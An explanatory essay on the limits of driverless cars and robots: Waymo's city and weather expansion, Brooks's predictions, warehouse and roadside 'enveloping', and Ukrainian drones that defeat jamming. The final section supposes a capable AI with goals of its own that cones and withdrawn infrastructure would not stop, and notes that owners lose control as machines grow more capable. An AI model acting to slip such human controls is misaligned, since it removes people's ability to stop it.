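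## How fast are the limits moving?

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and by late October 2026 it was carrying passengers in 15 American cities. The service can expand to new places or to new conditions, such as freeways, heavy rain and snow. Waymo has added places much faster than conditions, and it has since lost some of the conditions it added.

| Period | What Waymo added | What it withdrew |
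|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Phoenix | – |
| 2023–2024 | San Francisco, Los Angeles | – |
| 2025 | Austin, Atlanta, some freeways, San Jose airport | – |
| January to early July 2026 | Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando, Nashville | All freeways; service in Dallas and Atlanta during floods |
| Late July 2026 | Freeways again, starting in Phoenix | – |
| September 2026 | Denver, San Diego, Tampa | – |
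| October 2026 | Las Vegas and its airport, about 250 square miles in five other areas | – |
| November 2026 | – | All freeways; the Bay Area during storms |

### Counting the cities

Published counts of Waymo's cities differ. Quartz (2026) listed 11 in early July. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) gave a total of 14 on 1 September, which is those 11 plus the three new cities. Adding Las Vegas makes 15. Waymo's cars there went driverless in July, according to Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*. By 21 October the city had regular riders, and Waymo then offered them trips to the airport.

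In November, however, Aguilar Prieto (2026) put the number of "operating areas" at 13 in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. This figure probably leaves out Denver and Las Vegas, where Waymo was still admitting riders gradually. Omitting those two cities would account for the difference, but an operating area could also be something else, such as a group of neighbouring cities.

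A count of cities is a crude measure because fleets and service areas vary in size. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) cites August 2025 estimates of 800 Waymo cars in San Francisco and 36 in Atlanta. In October 2026 the Las Vegas service covered 24 square miles, according to Waymo (2026), whereas the Bay Area service had reached 260 square miles a year earlier.

### Fog, floods and freeways

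Waymo seems to have largely dealt with fog. In 2023, several of its cars pulled over in heavy fog in San Francisco and obstructed traffic, according to the Denver Gazette (2025). Brooks says Cruise used to shut down at any hint of fog. Waymo's current approval in California covers all fog and every hour of the day.

It covers all rain too, but the water that collects on the road afterwards is still a problem. In May 2026 an empty Waymo car in Atlanta drove into a flooded road and stood there for about an hour. Waymo said roads were flooding before the National Weather Service had issued any warning (Quartz, 2026). The company paused its service in Atlanta and in Dallas, where it had launched three months earlier (KERA News, *Waymo pauses robotaxi service in Dallas amid weather, safety concerns*, 2026). Waymo attributed its November pause in the Bay Area to storm forecasts, exceptionally high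 tides and public safety (Lund, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

Brooks had foreseen that such pauses could cause serious trouble in San Francisco, where Waymo is becoming an important part of the city's transport but has to stop in weather that human drivers can handle. Pauses will disrupt more people's travel as more of them give up their own cars.

The largest retreat was on freeways. Waymo had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. All five areas lost them after California's order over closed lanes and Waymo's own suspension elsewhere. This was a loss of permission, and the cars had not necessarily got worse at driving on freeways.

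### A year in Denver

Waymo announced its arrival in Denver on 2 September 2025, in *From the road* (2025). A company representative described its standard preparations to ArcaMax. People first drive the cars manually to map the area, then the cars drive themselves with an employee in the driver's seat, and finally with that seat empty. These preparations are partly meant to find local oddities, such as the horizontal traffic lights in Austin.

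A dozen Waymo cars, driven by employees, spent about five months mapping Denver (Metzger, *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?*). Waymo missed its hoped-for public opening "early in 2026", and on 8 July it was still promising driverless trips within weeks (Metzger, 2026, *No-mo drivers*). By 21 August employees had been riding for over a month, and cars often drove around empty (Chuang, 2026, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*). Waymo therefore took between ten and eleven months from its Denver announcement to start driverless trips, and twelve to offer the first public rides, on 1 September 2026.

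Prentzel (2026) reports that Waymo's Denver service began with dozens of cars in an area of 60 square miles. Denver covers about 155 square miles, and the airport takes up roughly a third of that. The service area is equal in size to about 39% of the city, or nearly 60% without the airport.

The airport was outside the area at launch, though Waymo was in talks to serve it. Freeways were also excluded, as Denver was never among the five areas with freeway service. Chuang describes the boundaries as self-imposed, so they are a permission limit set by the operator. Some may also reflect a capability limit. According to Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026), roadworks on Colfax had given the cars trouble before the launch. Colorado taxi companies were also challenging part of Waymo's state permit, so the outer limit could still shrink.

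### Will the cars drive in snow?

Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year. Nashville, previously the coldest city on Waymo's map, gets less than five, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

Snow sticks to a driverless car's sensors and covers the lane lines, so the car has to rely on its map and on the vehicles around it. Frances Zhu, a researcher at the Colorado School of Mines, told Metzger that partly ploughed roads are especially difficult because software has trouble with the kerb edges and snowbanks that people use as cues. Black ice is nearly invisible even to advanced sensors.

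Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company is preparing. Its software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from bare road, and adjusts the car's speed and braking when the tyres have less grip. Heating elements and a cleaning system keep the sensors clear. Each car also sends weather information to the rest of the fleet in its city. By October 2025 Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It also uses simulations and test tracks.

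Tens of thousands of miles is very little compared with the 270 million driverless miles Waymo had recorded by the end of June 2026. If the figure was 50,000, it would be about 0.02% of that total.

The winter of 2025–26 was supposed to provide more experience of snow, but Denver had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century. Waymo's spokesperson replied that the whole fleet learns from each car, including those that encountered snowstorms in Minneapolis. That shared learning should help cars recognise slush, but it helps less with knowing which Denver streets the ploughs reach last. In March 2026 Waymo released videos of its cars in snow in six cities. PhillyVoice noted that the street in the Philadelphia clip was freshly ploughed and only lightly dusted, though the clips from New York, Denver and Detroit showed harder conditions. Clips chosen by the company can show that its cars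 sometimes cope with snow, but not how often they fail.

In 2025 a Waymo product director told Boston officials that the company had not yet validated its cars for driverless operation in snow. When Waymo opened its Denver service a year later, it did not say whether the cars would drive in snow, TNW reports. As of early December 2026, Waymo does not appear to have announced any driverless passenger trips in snow, though the winter of 2026–27 has barely begun.

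The most useful evidence this winter would be how long Denver's service stays closed after each snowfall. If it reopens while snow still covers the streets, the limit has moved a long way. But if the service has to wait until the city ploughs, the cars depend on ploughing much as they depend on the city's lane lines.

Waymo has also announced a service in Toronto, which will not start until 2028. Experts quoted in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) think Waymo can overcome the problem of snow with more training data and time.

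### Detroit, the newest test

Waymo announced its Detroit service on 3 November 2025, in another post titled *From the road* (2025). It already had engineers in nearby Novi and had tested in the area in winter. Payne (2025) expected the service to start around the downtown stadiums and spread slowly from there, in *Waymo driverless ride-hailing service is coming to Motown*. On 6 October 2026, Kast and Grainer (2026) reported in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* that fully driverless testing had begun.

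Detroit therefore took about eleven months to reach driverless testing, much the same as Denver, despite Waymo's long experience in the region. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) calls going driverless in a new city "routine". Waymo may not prepare any one city much faster than before, but it now prepares many at once, which took it from five cities at the end of 2025 to 15 ten months later. Such growth depends on money and staff at least as much as on better software.

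### Can a system skip the local preparation?

Tesla and Wayve aim to build software that can drive in a new city with little or no local mapping. If they succeed, a year of work like Waymo's in Denver would be mostly unnecessary, and a company could start service in hundreds of towns with one software update.

Tesla's driverless service has so far been much smaller than Waymo's. According to Brooks, it began in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. Tesla's chief executive promised 500 cars there by the end of the year, then reduced the target to about 60. In a mid-2026 post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks wrote that Tesla's taxis still had a person on board or in a car following behind. Amazon's Zoox, which does run cars with no driver, served only small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

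Tesla has since begun testing its Cybercab, a car designed as a robotaxi, around Detroit, according to WJR's *Tesla Cybercabs Join Waymo in Detroit's Robotaxi Race* (2026). This should allow a better comparison, because Tesla and Waymo will face the same winter. However, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) points out that Tesla relies on cameras alone, whereas Waymo also uses radar and lidar. If Tesla's cars do worse in snow, it will be hard to tell whether the cause is the missing sensors, the lack of a detailed map, or both.

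Wayve supplies driving software to other companies and had no driverless service open to the public at the end of 2025.

The largest Chinese operators had gone further by then. Baidu reported in autumn 2025 that Apollo Go was giving about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week. Its rival Pony.ai was charging for driverless rides in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. These figures predate the Wuhan stoppage and China's suspension of authorisations, so they don't reliably show how large the services are now.

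A system that needs no map would still need local testing. Tesla is testing in Detroit before it opens there, and a developer cannot know that its software recognizes Austin's horizontal traffic lights correctly without testing it there. Doing without a map may therefore save less time than it seems. In Denver, mapping took at least five of the ten to eleven months before driverless trips began, but Waymo was probably collecting test data on the same drives.

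### Who is still unserved?

At least nine in ten Americans probably live outside Waymo's service areas. Waymo does not say how many people live inside them, but if its 15 areas average 150 square miles, or 2,250 in total, and have 6,000 people per square mile, they would contain 13.5 million people, about 4% of the US population. Doubling the average area and assuming 8,000 people per square mile raises the share to only about 10%.

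The share of roads is even smaller. If each square mile has 20 miles of road, the areas would contain 45,000 of the country's roughly 4.2 million miles of road, or about 1%.

| Where or when there is no service | Probable main cause |
|---|---|
| Denver's streets under snow | Capability |
| Freeways in California | Permission, because of a capability problem |
| Freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin | Waymo's own permission limit, for the same reason |
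| New York | Permission |
| Munich | Permission, and validation for winter |
| Suburbs just outside a service area | Cost and unfinished validation |
| Small towns | Cost |

TNW reports that local rules blocked a plan for New York. In Munich, where Waymo wants to run a service by late 2027, European law requires a vehicle's formal approval to cover the range of weather it can drive in, so a company cannot decide on its own that its cars are ready for snow. Germany's approval authority also puts the limit for fully automated vehicles in small series at 1,500 a year across the European Union, half the number of vehicles Waymo had in February 2026.

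Cost probably keeps robotaxis from more people than any other limit. A local service needs a depot, staff, a map and months of testing, whether many people use it or few. If these cost $5 million a year, they add $5 to each fare in a city with a million rides a year, but $100 in a town with 50,000. (These figures are invented.) So a small town may have no robotaxis even if the cars could drive there.

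Snow and floods tend to interrupt service on certain days more than they rule out whole places. Denver is in the service area, although the cars may stay in their depot after a blizzard, and the roads of a northern suburb are dry for most of the year. So for a typical American without service, the environment seems to be a weaker obstacle than money and validation time. The exceptions are people whose roads are unpaved, often flooded, or under snow for months.

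### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks published a set of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since. Many readers at the time thought them gloomy. He often compares them with 20 forecasts industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of those forecasts were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none as fulfilled.

One of his own predictions was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. In his mid-2026 post, 18 months before that date, he declared that the prediction would hold even if services with remote staff counted as driverless. He reasoned that Waymo would operate in ten cities by the end of 2026 and could not expand to 50 within a year.

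Waymo has already beaten the number Brooks used. To prove him wrong, it would have to grow by a factor of 3.3, from 15 cities to about 50, and it has just tripled in ten months. Even so, Brooks will probably be right, because another tripling would give 45, and Waymo lists only 30 American cities that it serves or is working on.

He did worse when he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like this, eight years early. He still does not count the prediction as a miss, because people help the cars remotely and the cars stop in fewer places than human drivers do.

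Brooks's critics have their best case here. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, an online discussion started by calvinfo, one commenter accuses him of "rules lawyering". The commenter notes that in California in 2024, Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement, which is when a person or the system ends automated driving. Brooks says that cars are believed to get remote help every few miles. Both could be true, since a car can get remote help without ending automated driving.

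Waymo's staffing limits how high the rate Brooks mentions could be. If each request takes 30 seconds, the 70 remote agents on duty can answer at most 8,400 an hour. If half of Waymo's 3,000 cars were driving at an average of 15 miles an hour, they would cover 22,500 miles every hour, or 2.7 miles for each request answered. Cars that needed help every few miles would therefore keep the agents busy almost constantly, which suggests that the true rate is lower, unless most requests take only a few seconds.

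Brooks's prediction was too pessimistic about timing, since a passenger in San Francisco could take an ordinary trip with nobody at the wheel years before he expected it. The cars depend partly on remote staff, and Brooks is right that they add to the cost, but that objection is also irrelevant to how fast the limits are moving.

His predictions about robots in homes have been more accurate so far. He predicted that before 2026 no lab would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. By mid-2026 he had seen no such demonstration, and he now doubts his date of 2030 for an expensive product. Physical Intelligence's robot worked in three unfamiliar homes, but it ran on wheels and could not have climbed stairs.

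### Does each step get harder?

Waymo says its progress comes from one general driving system that learns from every mile and needs less work in each new place. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving software work, is less optimistic. In *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, strangecosmos quotes him describing a "march of nines", in which going from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes as much work as going from 90% to 99% did. He also thinks deployments have stayed small because the cars are not yet economical.

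An incident outside Brooks's house in November 2025 illustrates what the later nines involve. A delivery truck was parked on the steep, narrow San Francisco street with a nine-foot load sticking out from its lift. An empty Waymo car came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards it until it backed up, but it tried twice more before turning round, probably on instructions from remote staff. He believed it had not detected the truck driver, whom it could have hurt. He thought any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round at once.

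A fleet may have to drive a very long way to encounter such a scene even once. If a certain kind happens once in 100 million miles, Waymo's 270 million miles would include about 2.7 examples. For a kind that is ten times rarer, the expected number is 0.27, and the chance of having met it at all is

1 − exp(−0.27) ≈ 24%

To get the same amount of experience of the rarer kind, the fleet needs ten times as many miles, and how long that takes depends on how fast the fleet grows. If its total mileage doubles every year, each tenfold increase takes about 3.3 years, and progress looks steady, as Waymo describes it. If the fleet stops growing and drives 250 million miles a year, the first tenfold increase takes almost ten years and the next takes 97.

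Waymo's total mileage more than doubled between mid-2025 and mid-2026, so the optimistic version fits the recent past. That growth cannot continue indefinitely because demand for taxi trips is limited. Simulation can replace some of the missing miles, but engineers must first imagine a scene or record a similar one.

Waymo's cars gain experience in snow more slowly than their total mileage suggests. A dozen cars that each drive 100 miles on 20 snowy days would add 24,000 miles in a winter, and a warm winter like Denver's would add almost none. A thousand cars in northern cities could add two million miles. Waymo's expansion into Denver and Detroit may therefore speed up its work on snow, if the cars drive in it. When Waymo keeps its fleet in the depot during a storm, it avoids an accident or a traffic jam but also loses a day of practice, unless it sends some cars out with a specialist at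 the wheel.

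## Are places being rebuilt to suit machines?

Some owners alter places specifically for machines, for example by sticking codes to a warehouse floor or giving robots a data link to a lift. Cities plough snow mainly for human drivers, but this can also make a street passable for a robotaxi. Both kinds of change let machines work in more places without improving their abilities.

### Dishwashers and self-lacing shoes

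A dishwasher cleans plates in a waterproof box with racks and jets of water, so it does not need to recognise or hold a plate, as a humanoid robot at a sink would. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this kind of design enveloping, after the "envelope" of an industrial robot, the space in which it can work successfully. In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2019), he argues that AI will do best where people can fit the environment to what the machine can already do.

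Floridi separates a task's complexity from its difficulty. Complexity is the computing time and memory a task takes, and difficulty is the skill it takes, such as control of the fingers. Tying a shoelace is simple but difficult, while chess is complex but easy in this sense. Machines cope well with complexity but badly with difficulty, so Floridi expects designers to turn difficult tasks into complex ones. Nike did this with a shoe it launched in 2016, which tightens itself with a sensor, a motor and cables, so no robot has to tie a bow.

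Floridi accepted that a more sophisticated machine needs less enveloping, meaning less adaptation of its surroundings. But he doubted that humanoids would ever do the ironing at home and expected box-like appliances to do it instead. That forecast looks less certain now. FoldiMate, one of the two laundry machines he named, never became a household appliance, while robot arms running Physical Intelligence's models fold clothes in laundromats. Those arms are not humanoids, so he may still be right about humanoids.

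Enveloping usually means that a designer prepares a place in advance, but an agent can also keep its own surroundings in order. In *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* (1991), Hammond and Converse pointed out that an agent that acts in the same world for a long time can create and maintain regularities there, as well as discover them. They returned to the idea with Grass in *The stabilization of environments* (1995). For example, someone who always puts the open box of cornflakes back in the same cupboard does not have to search for it at breakfast.

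Agre and Horswill give a larger example in *Lifeworld Analysis*. Hospital staff constantly wash their hands, sterilise instruments and disinfect surfaces, and they would carry on even if the hospital briefly had no patients. If they instead monitored every patient for infection and treated each one who became seriously ill, they would face a hard detection problem. The routine avoids that problem, but somebody has to keep it up every day. In the terms of Horswill's habitat analysis, both methods increase the number of places that have the properties an agent needs.

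### A million robots in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon passed one million warehouse robots in June 2025. They work in more than 300 buildings alongside nearly 1.6 million people, according to Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026). Most of the robots only move things. Staff used to walk between the shelves to collect an order, but now a low cart brings the shelves to them.

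One such cart, Hercules, relies on floor codes and central planning software, like the warehouse cart described earlier. It also has a camera to distinguish between people, shelves and other robots, though Amazon lets only authorised specialists into the area where it drives. At one site in California, 25 to 30 people per shift wear a vest that signals to the robots. Amazon says that if an item falls off a shelf, one of them can walk in to fetch it while the robots slow down or take another route.

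Amazon entered this business in 2012 by buying Kiva Systems, which made the carts, for $775 million. In June 2026 it announced a €10 billion investment in its European warehouse network, though that sum covers far more than robots (BNN Bloomberg, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*, 2026). *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a visit to a site that can handle more than a million items a day. Amazon estimated that its newest sites would be 25% more productive, and says that better traffic software has improved its robots' travel times by 10%.

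The carts solved the problem of carrying goods, but not the problem of picking them up. In October 2026 Amazon had only a few thousand robot arms that could grasp products or packages, according to Huxiu, a Chinese business site that drew on an interview with the head of Amazon's robotics business. One of the newest arms, Vulcan, has force sensors and reaches into the highest and lowest compartments of a shelf, so that staff climb fewer ladders. Between January and March 2025 it attempted 5,157 picks and completed 4,690, or 90.9%. But about 19.4% of requests went to a person because the software could not plan a pick. If Vulcan attempted all the others, it completed

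0.806 × 0.909 ≈ 73%

of all requests. A failure can also send the whole shelf on an extra trip to a person's workstation.

The floor and shelves are standard, but the products vary. Amazon could make grasping easier by putting everything in identical boxes, but that would require more packaging and storage space across hundreds of millions of products. It is investing in more capable machines instead. It planned to more than double its number of robotic arms during 2026 and to expand the use of Vulcan in 2027, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). Its Proteus robot already uses sensors to move freely among staff, whereas Hercules needs a closed floor. Even in a building that one company controls completely, enveloping (adapting the environment to the robots) seems to be cheaper for some tasks, and using more capable robots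 for others.

The structure also needs staff to maintain it. When Fortune (2024) and other news organisations visited a large Amazon warehouse near Nashville, the tour started late because people were repairing one of the robotic systems. Amazon's site in Shreveport, Louisiana, has ten times as many robots as its other sites and needs 30% more people in reliability, maintenance and engineering jobs, according to Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*.

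A single owner can also drop a project quickly. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by late February 2026, according to an update to Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology*. A city that had rebuilt its junctions around one company's cars could not have changed course so easily.

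### Sending road data to cars

China is trying to equip road junctions to send traffic data to cars. In 2024 its industry ministry and other government bodies chose 20 cities and groups of cities for trials of what they call vehicle-road-cloud integration. Cameras, radar and lidar at a junction detect road users, and a roadside computer or cloud service sends the results to connected cars, along with the state of the traffic lights. With this data, a car can respond to a traffic light obscured by glare or a cyclist hidden behind a parked lorry.

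The equipment is expensive. A plan that Beijing put out to tender in 2024 covered about 6,050 junctions at a cost of roughly 9.9 billion yuan, or 1.6 million yuan (about $230,000) each. Whether that is good value depends on how many vehicles use the data. Suppose, using invented figures, that equipping a junction costs $200,000, the equipment lasts ten years, and running it costs $20,000 a year, for a total of $40,000 a year. Each crossing then costs about $5.50 if 20 robotaxis pass through a day, or about half a cent if 20,000 connected vehicles do. A city therefore has little reason to build the system before most cars can use it, and carmakers have little reason to rely on it before most junctions have it.

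A car that leaves the equipped district must also be able to drive without the roadside data. Its maker has to pay for good sensors and software anyway, so the junction equipment supplements them but replaces very little. A developer could save money on a vehicle that never left the district, but that vehicle would be similar to an airport shuttle.

Wuhan is one of the trial cities. According to commentary on the Apollo Go cars that stalled there, they stopped because they lost their connection to Baidu's own cloud service. If that is right, the city's roadside equipment may not have been involved.

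Publishing a list of roadworks is much cheaper than equipping junctions. The US Department of Transportation supports a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, that road agencies can use to publish where and when they are closing lanes. A car with this data can plan a route around a closure before its cameras detect the first cone. Waymo's cars entered planned closures in Phoenix after failing to recognise the signs, a mistake that a good feed should prevent.

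The feed is most useful as a second source. Suppose a car recognises 99% of closures by itself and the feed lists 95% of them. If the errors were independent, the car would miss both warnings at

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or one closure in 2,000, compared with one in 100 without the feed. A car that relied on the feed alone would miss one in 20. (These rates are invented as well.) The errors are probably not independent, because a crew that puts out its cones carelessly may also forget to update the data. Roadworks start late, finish early and move during the night. Some warning boards now report their position automatically when a worker switches them on, which removes one of the steps that people forget.

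### Lifts that a robot can call

A robot on wheels cannot use stairs, and to use a lift it has to find the button, press it, recognise that the doors have opened, and work out which floor it has reached. A data link to the lift's controller removes all of these tasks. The robot requests a floor and receives a message when the doors are open. Automatic doors and electronic locks can work the same way.

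The South Korean internet company Naver designed its second headquarters, which opened near Seoul in 2022, to accommodate robots. The tower has a lift system for robots only, and about a hundred of them deliver parcels and coffee to staff. An ordinary hotel or hospital is more likely to connect its existing lifts to the robots. The robots then share the lifts with guests or patients, and a robot that loses its connection mid-trip may block the doors.

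| Structure | What the machine no longer has to work out | Who mainly pays for upkeep | What may happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed warehouse floor | Its position, and a path through crowds | The warehouse company | Carts wait for repairs |
| Equipped junction | The colour of the light, and who is out of sight | The city | Cars rely on their own sensors, or stop |
| Roadworks feed | Where a planned closure begins | Road agencies and contractors | Cars rely on signs and cones |
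| Connected lift | How to find and press a button | The building's owner | Robots stay on one floor or get stuck in the lift |

### Why streets are harder to envelop than warehouses

Agre and Horswill observe that public spaces offer fewer guarantees than private or shared ones. Amazon can decide who walks across a warehouse floor, replace a worn floor code overnight and dismiss an employee who moves one. Pedestrians, shops, water companies and several public agencies all use or manage a street, and no single one of them can guarantee that the lane lines will stay visible.

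The number of places matters too. Suppose that preparing one place costs *k*, that there are *P* places, and that making the machine skilful enough to manage without preparation costs *R*, which the developer pays once because software is cheap to copy. Preparing the places is cheaper when

*P* × *k* < *R*

If *k* were $5 million and *R* were $2 billion, both invented values, preparing 300 warehouses would cost $1.5 billion, less than developing the skill. Preparing all of the roughly 19,500 towns and cities in the United States would cost nearly $100 billion. A warehouse company would therefore change its buildings, while a company that wanted to drive everywhere would improve its cars. The formula leaves out maintenance, which adds to the cost of the prepared places every year.

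Floridi made a similar distinction in 2019. He thought an airport shuttle could plausibly drive itself, but the school bus serving his village could not, because its driver has to deal with snow and with country roads without satellite coverage. He expected driverless cars to become a commodity only once people had enveloped the environment around the cars.

Waymo's expansion only partly fits Floridi's argument. The company reached 15 cities mostly on streets that had not been rebuilt for it, so Floridi seems to have underestimated how much better software could do without physical changes. But Waymo also maps each city at its own expense and keeps remote staff on call. This envelope is made of information, and the streets stay physically the same. It is much cheaper than roadside equipment and doesn't require the agreement of other road users.

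### Do people end up working for the machines?

Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, warned that technologies might shape our surroundings and "constrain us to adjust to them", because adjusting would be the best or only way to make things work. Warehouses are the obvious place to look for this. When a robotic cart brings the shelves to a worker, the worker no longer walks for miles but also loses the short breaks between items. According to Spider's Web, Brad Greenwood, a professor at George Mason University, points out that the robot in effect sets the worker's pace.

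The injury figures support both Amazon and its critics. A study in the *ILR Review* found that severe injuries were 40% lower in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, while minor injuries linked to repetitive movement were 77% higher, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). To illustrate with invented counts, if a traditional warehouse had two severe and four minor injuries a year for every 100 workers, a robotic one would have 1.2 severe and 7.1 minor injuries, for a total of 8.3 instead of 6. This may be why a union group, the Strategic Organizing Center, found higher injury rates in robotic warehouses for 2017 to 2020.

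Amazon calls such findings flawed and out of date. It says that since 2019 its recorded injury rate has fallen by 43%, and its rate of injuries that cause lost working time by 70%. These figures cover the whole company and do not compare buildings with and without robots, so they do not answer the criticism. Workers posting on Reddit described the robotic sites as physically easier but mentally harder. A slower cart schedule would keep the reduction in lifting and restore some of the breaks, but it would lower output, which Amazon may not accept.

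The objection is weaker on streets and in buildings because machines there often need what people need. Kerb ramps, level floors, automatic doors and working lifts help wheelchair users and parents with prams as well as delivery robots. Repainting lane lines for driverless cars would also help human drivers at night, and a navigation app can use the same roadworks data as a robotaxi.

This reply covers only features that people can use too. Pedestrians can't use a code on the floor, and a robots-only lift takes up space that could have held another passenger lift. Even shared features can cause conflict when a person and a robot need them at the same time. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot blocked a kerb ramp meant for wheelchair users like Emily Ackerman, who needed it to get out of the road and couldn't fit past the robot.

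### Structure that an owner can take away

Whoever provides a feature that a machine needs can withdraw it. A building manager who lets a robot call the lift can cancel its access, and the robot is then stuck on its floor, because it cannot climb stairs or press the button. The manager can do this to one robot without inconveniencing anybody else. Scraping the lane lines off a road, by contrast, would affect every driver, so a city is unlikely to stop a fleet of self-driving cars that way.

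The owner of a place can stop a machine by removing a feature only if the machine cannot work without it. Removing the codes from a warehouse floor would leave Hercules unable to navigate but would barely affect Proteus. As developers make their machines more capable, owners lose some of this control without anyone deciding that they should.

Losing a feature may also make a machine more dangerous without stopping it. A robotaxi that no longer received data about roadworks could keep driving and would be more likely to enter a closed lane. Withdrawing the data would reliably stop the car only if the operator had designed it to park safely whenever the data disappeared. With that design, an accidental failure would also stop the whole fleet, much as dark traffic signals held up Waymo's cars across San Francisco in December 2025. A city could reduce that risk by paying for backup power and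 a second data link.

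## Would the same limits hold a machine that is not built to be careful?

A traffic cone on the bonnet stops a robotaxi because its developers want it to stop. Somebody who builds or runs a machine for another purpose may want it to keep going, and a very capable AI might have goals of its own. So much of what stops a robotaxi may not stop other machines:

1. Cones, signs and people on foot stop robotaxis mainly because developers build robotaxis to avoid harm and follow rules.
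2. Developers choose this caution, and a machine can work without it.
3. A machine with a different designer, a different operator or goals of its own may not have it.
4. Cones, signs and people on foot may therefore fail to stop that machine.

### How much of a robotaxi's caution is a choice?

In the protests and street attacks described earlier, the cars usually stayed put because they were designed to be cautious, rather than because they were physically unable to move. Cones are also less dependable than those protests suggest, since Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in 2026 even though the company wanted them to stay out.

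Some of the caution protects the machine itself. A robotaxi that drove into everything in its way would soon break a sensor or a wheel, so even an operator with no concern for other people would keep much of the collision avoidance. Ukrainian units also try to avoid losing their ground robots. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that a unit typically has two or three for every 30 soldiers and cannot risk losing one to save another, so the soldiers use them only for specialised jobs, such as carrying ammunition or evacuating the wounded.

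Caution also makes up for missing abilities. A car that stops at a flooded road because it cannot judge the depth would still be unable to judge it if its operator removed the rule. Suppose that each hazard a careful car would stop for has a 5% chance of disabling a car that drives on. A reckless car gets past one such hazard 95% of the time, but past 20 of them only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of the time. That would ruin a taxi company, which needs its cars back every evening. It matters much less to someone who needs a machine to make one trip.

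How reliable a machine has to be also depends on its purpose. A cheap weapon could be very effective even if it missed three times in ten, but a taxi that failed to arrive that often would have no customers. An operator who doesn't mind hurting people or losing machines can therefore use them in conditions that a robotaxi company would have to avoid.

We have plenty of evidence about machines designed and operated to do harm, because armies use them every day, but no comparable evidence about robots with goals of their own. Such a robot might be quite careful with its body if it needed it later, but that would give it no reason to stop for a traffic cone.

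### What happened to jamming in Ukraine

Military drones in Ukraine fly into places that an enemy has altered to stop them. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and more than 70% by 2025.

Jamming was an early defence. It cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, and can stop a drone without touching it. It works on machines that need a data link, much as a lost cloud connection apparently stopped Baidu's cars in Wuhan.

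Both armies have since found ways to do without radio. Fibre-optic drones, which emerged in 2024, exchange pictures and commands with the pilot through a thin cable. Other drones carry a small computer that can finish the flight without the pilot. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which a pilot selected a moving car and let go of the controls, and the drone flew to the car on its own. This system takes over for the last 500 metres.

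The most widely quoted hit rates come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by CSIS, a Washington research institute, based on dozens of interviews. It reports that automatic navigation raised the success rate of strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. If each drone succeeds independently with probability *p*, a unit needs 1/*p* drones per success on average, or about seven at 15% and 1.3 at 75%. This roughly fits the institute's finding that one or two drones could now do the work of eight or nine.

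War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, gives a similar figure with guidance, about 80%, but its figure without guidance, 30–50%, is much higher than the one from CSIS. The difference may come from the pilots, the targets or the amount of jamming. Neither source describes a controlled trial. CSIS also notes that the guided strikes are not very precise, and Ukrainian forces expect them to land within a reasonable distance of the target rather than on an exact point.

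Some experienced operators disagree that guidance helps. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, quotes an officer whose pilots would never use automatic lock-on while they still had a video feed. The officer said it made the drones far less effective except against certain targets. It helped most with objects that have a regular outline, such as air defence systems and antennas.

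Both accounts could be right. Suppose a skilled pilot succeeds 60% of the time with a working link and never without one, and automatic guidance succeeds 40% of the time either way. If jamming cuts the link on half of all flights, pilots alone succeed 30% of the time and automatic guidance 40%. Pilots who hand over only when they lose the link succeed

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%

of the time. (These figures are invented.) Guidance then looks excellent to a unit under heavy jamming and disappointing to one with a clear picture. It would also explain why pilots still matter so much. LSE IDEAS (2026) cites an estimate that a pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80% of a mission's success.

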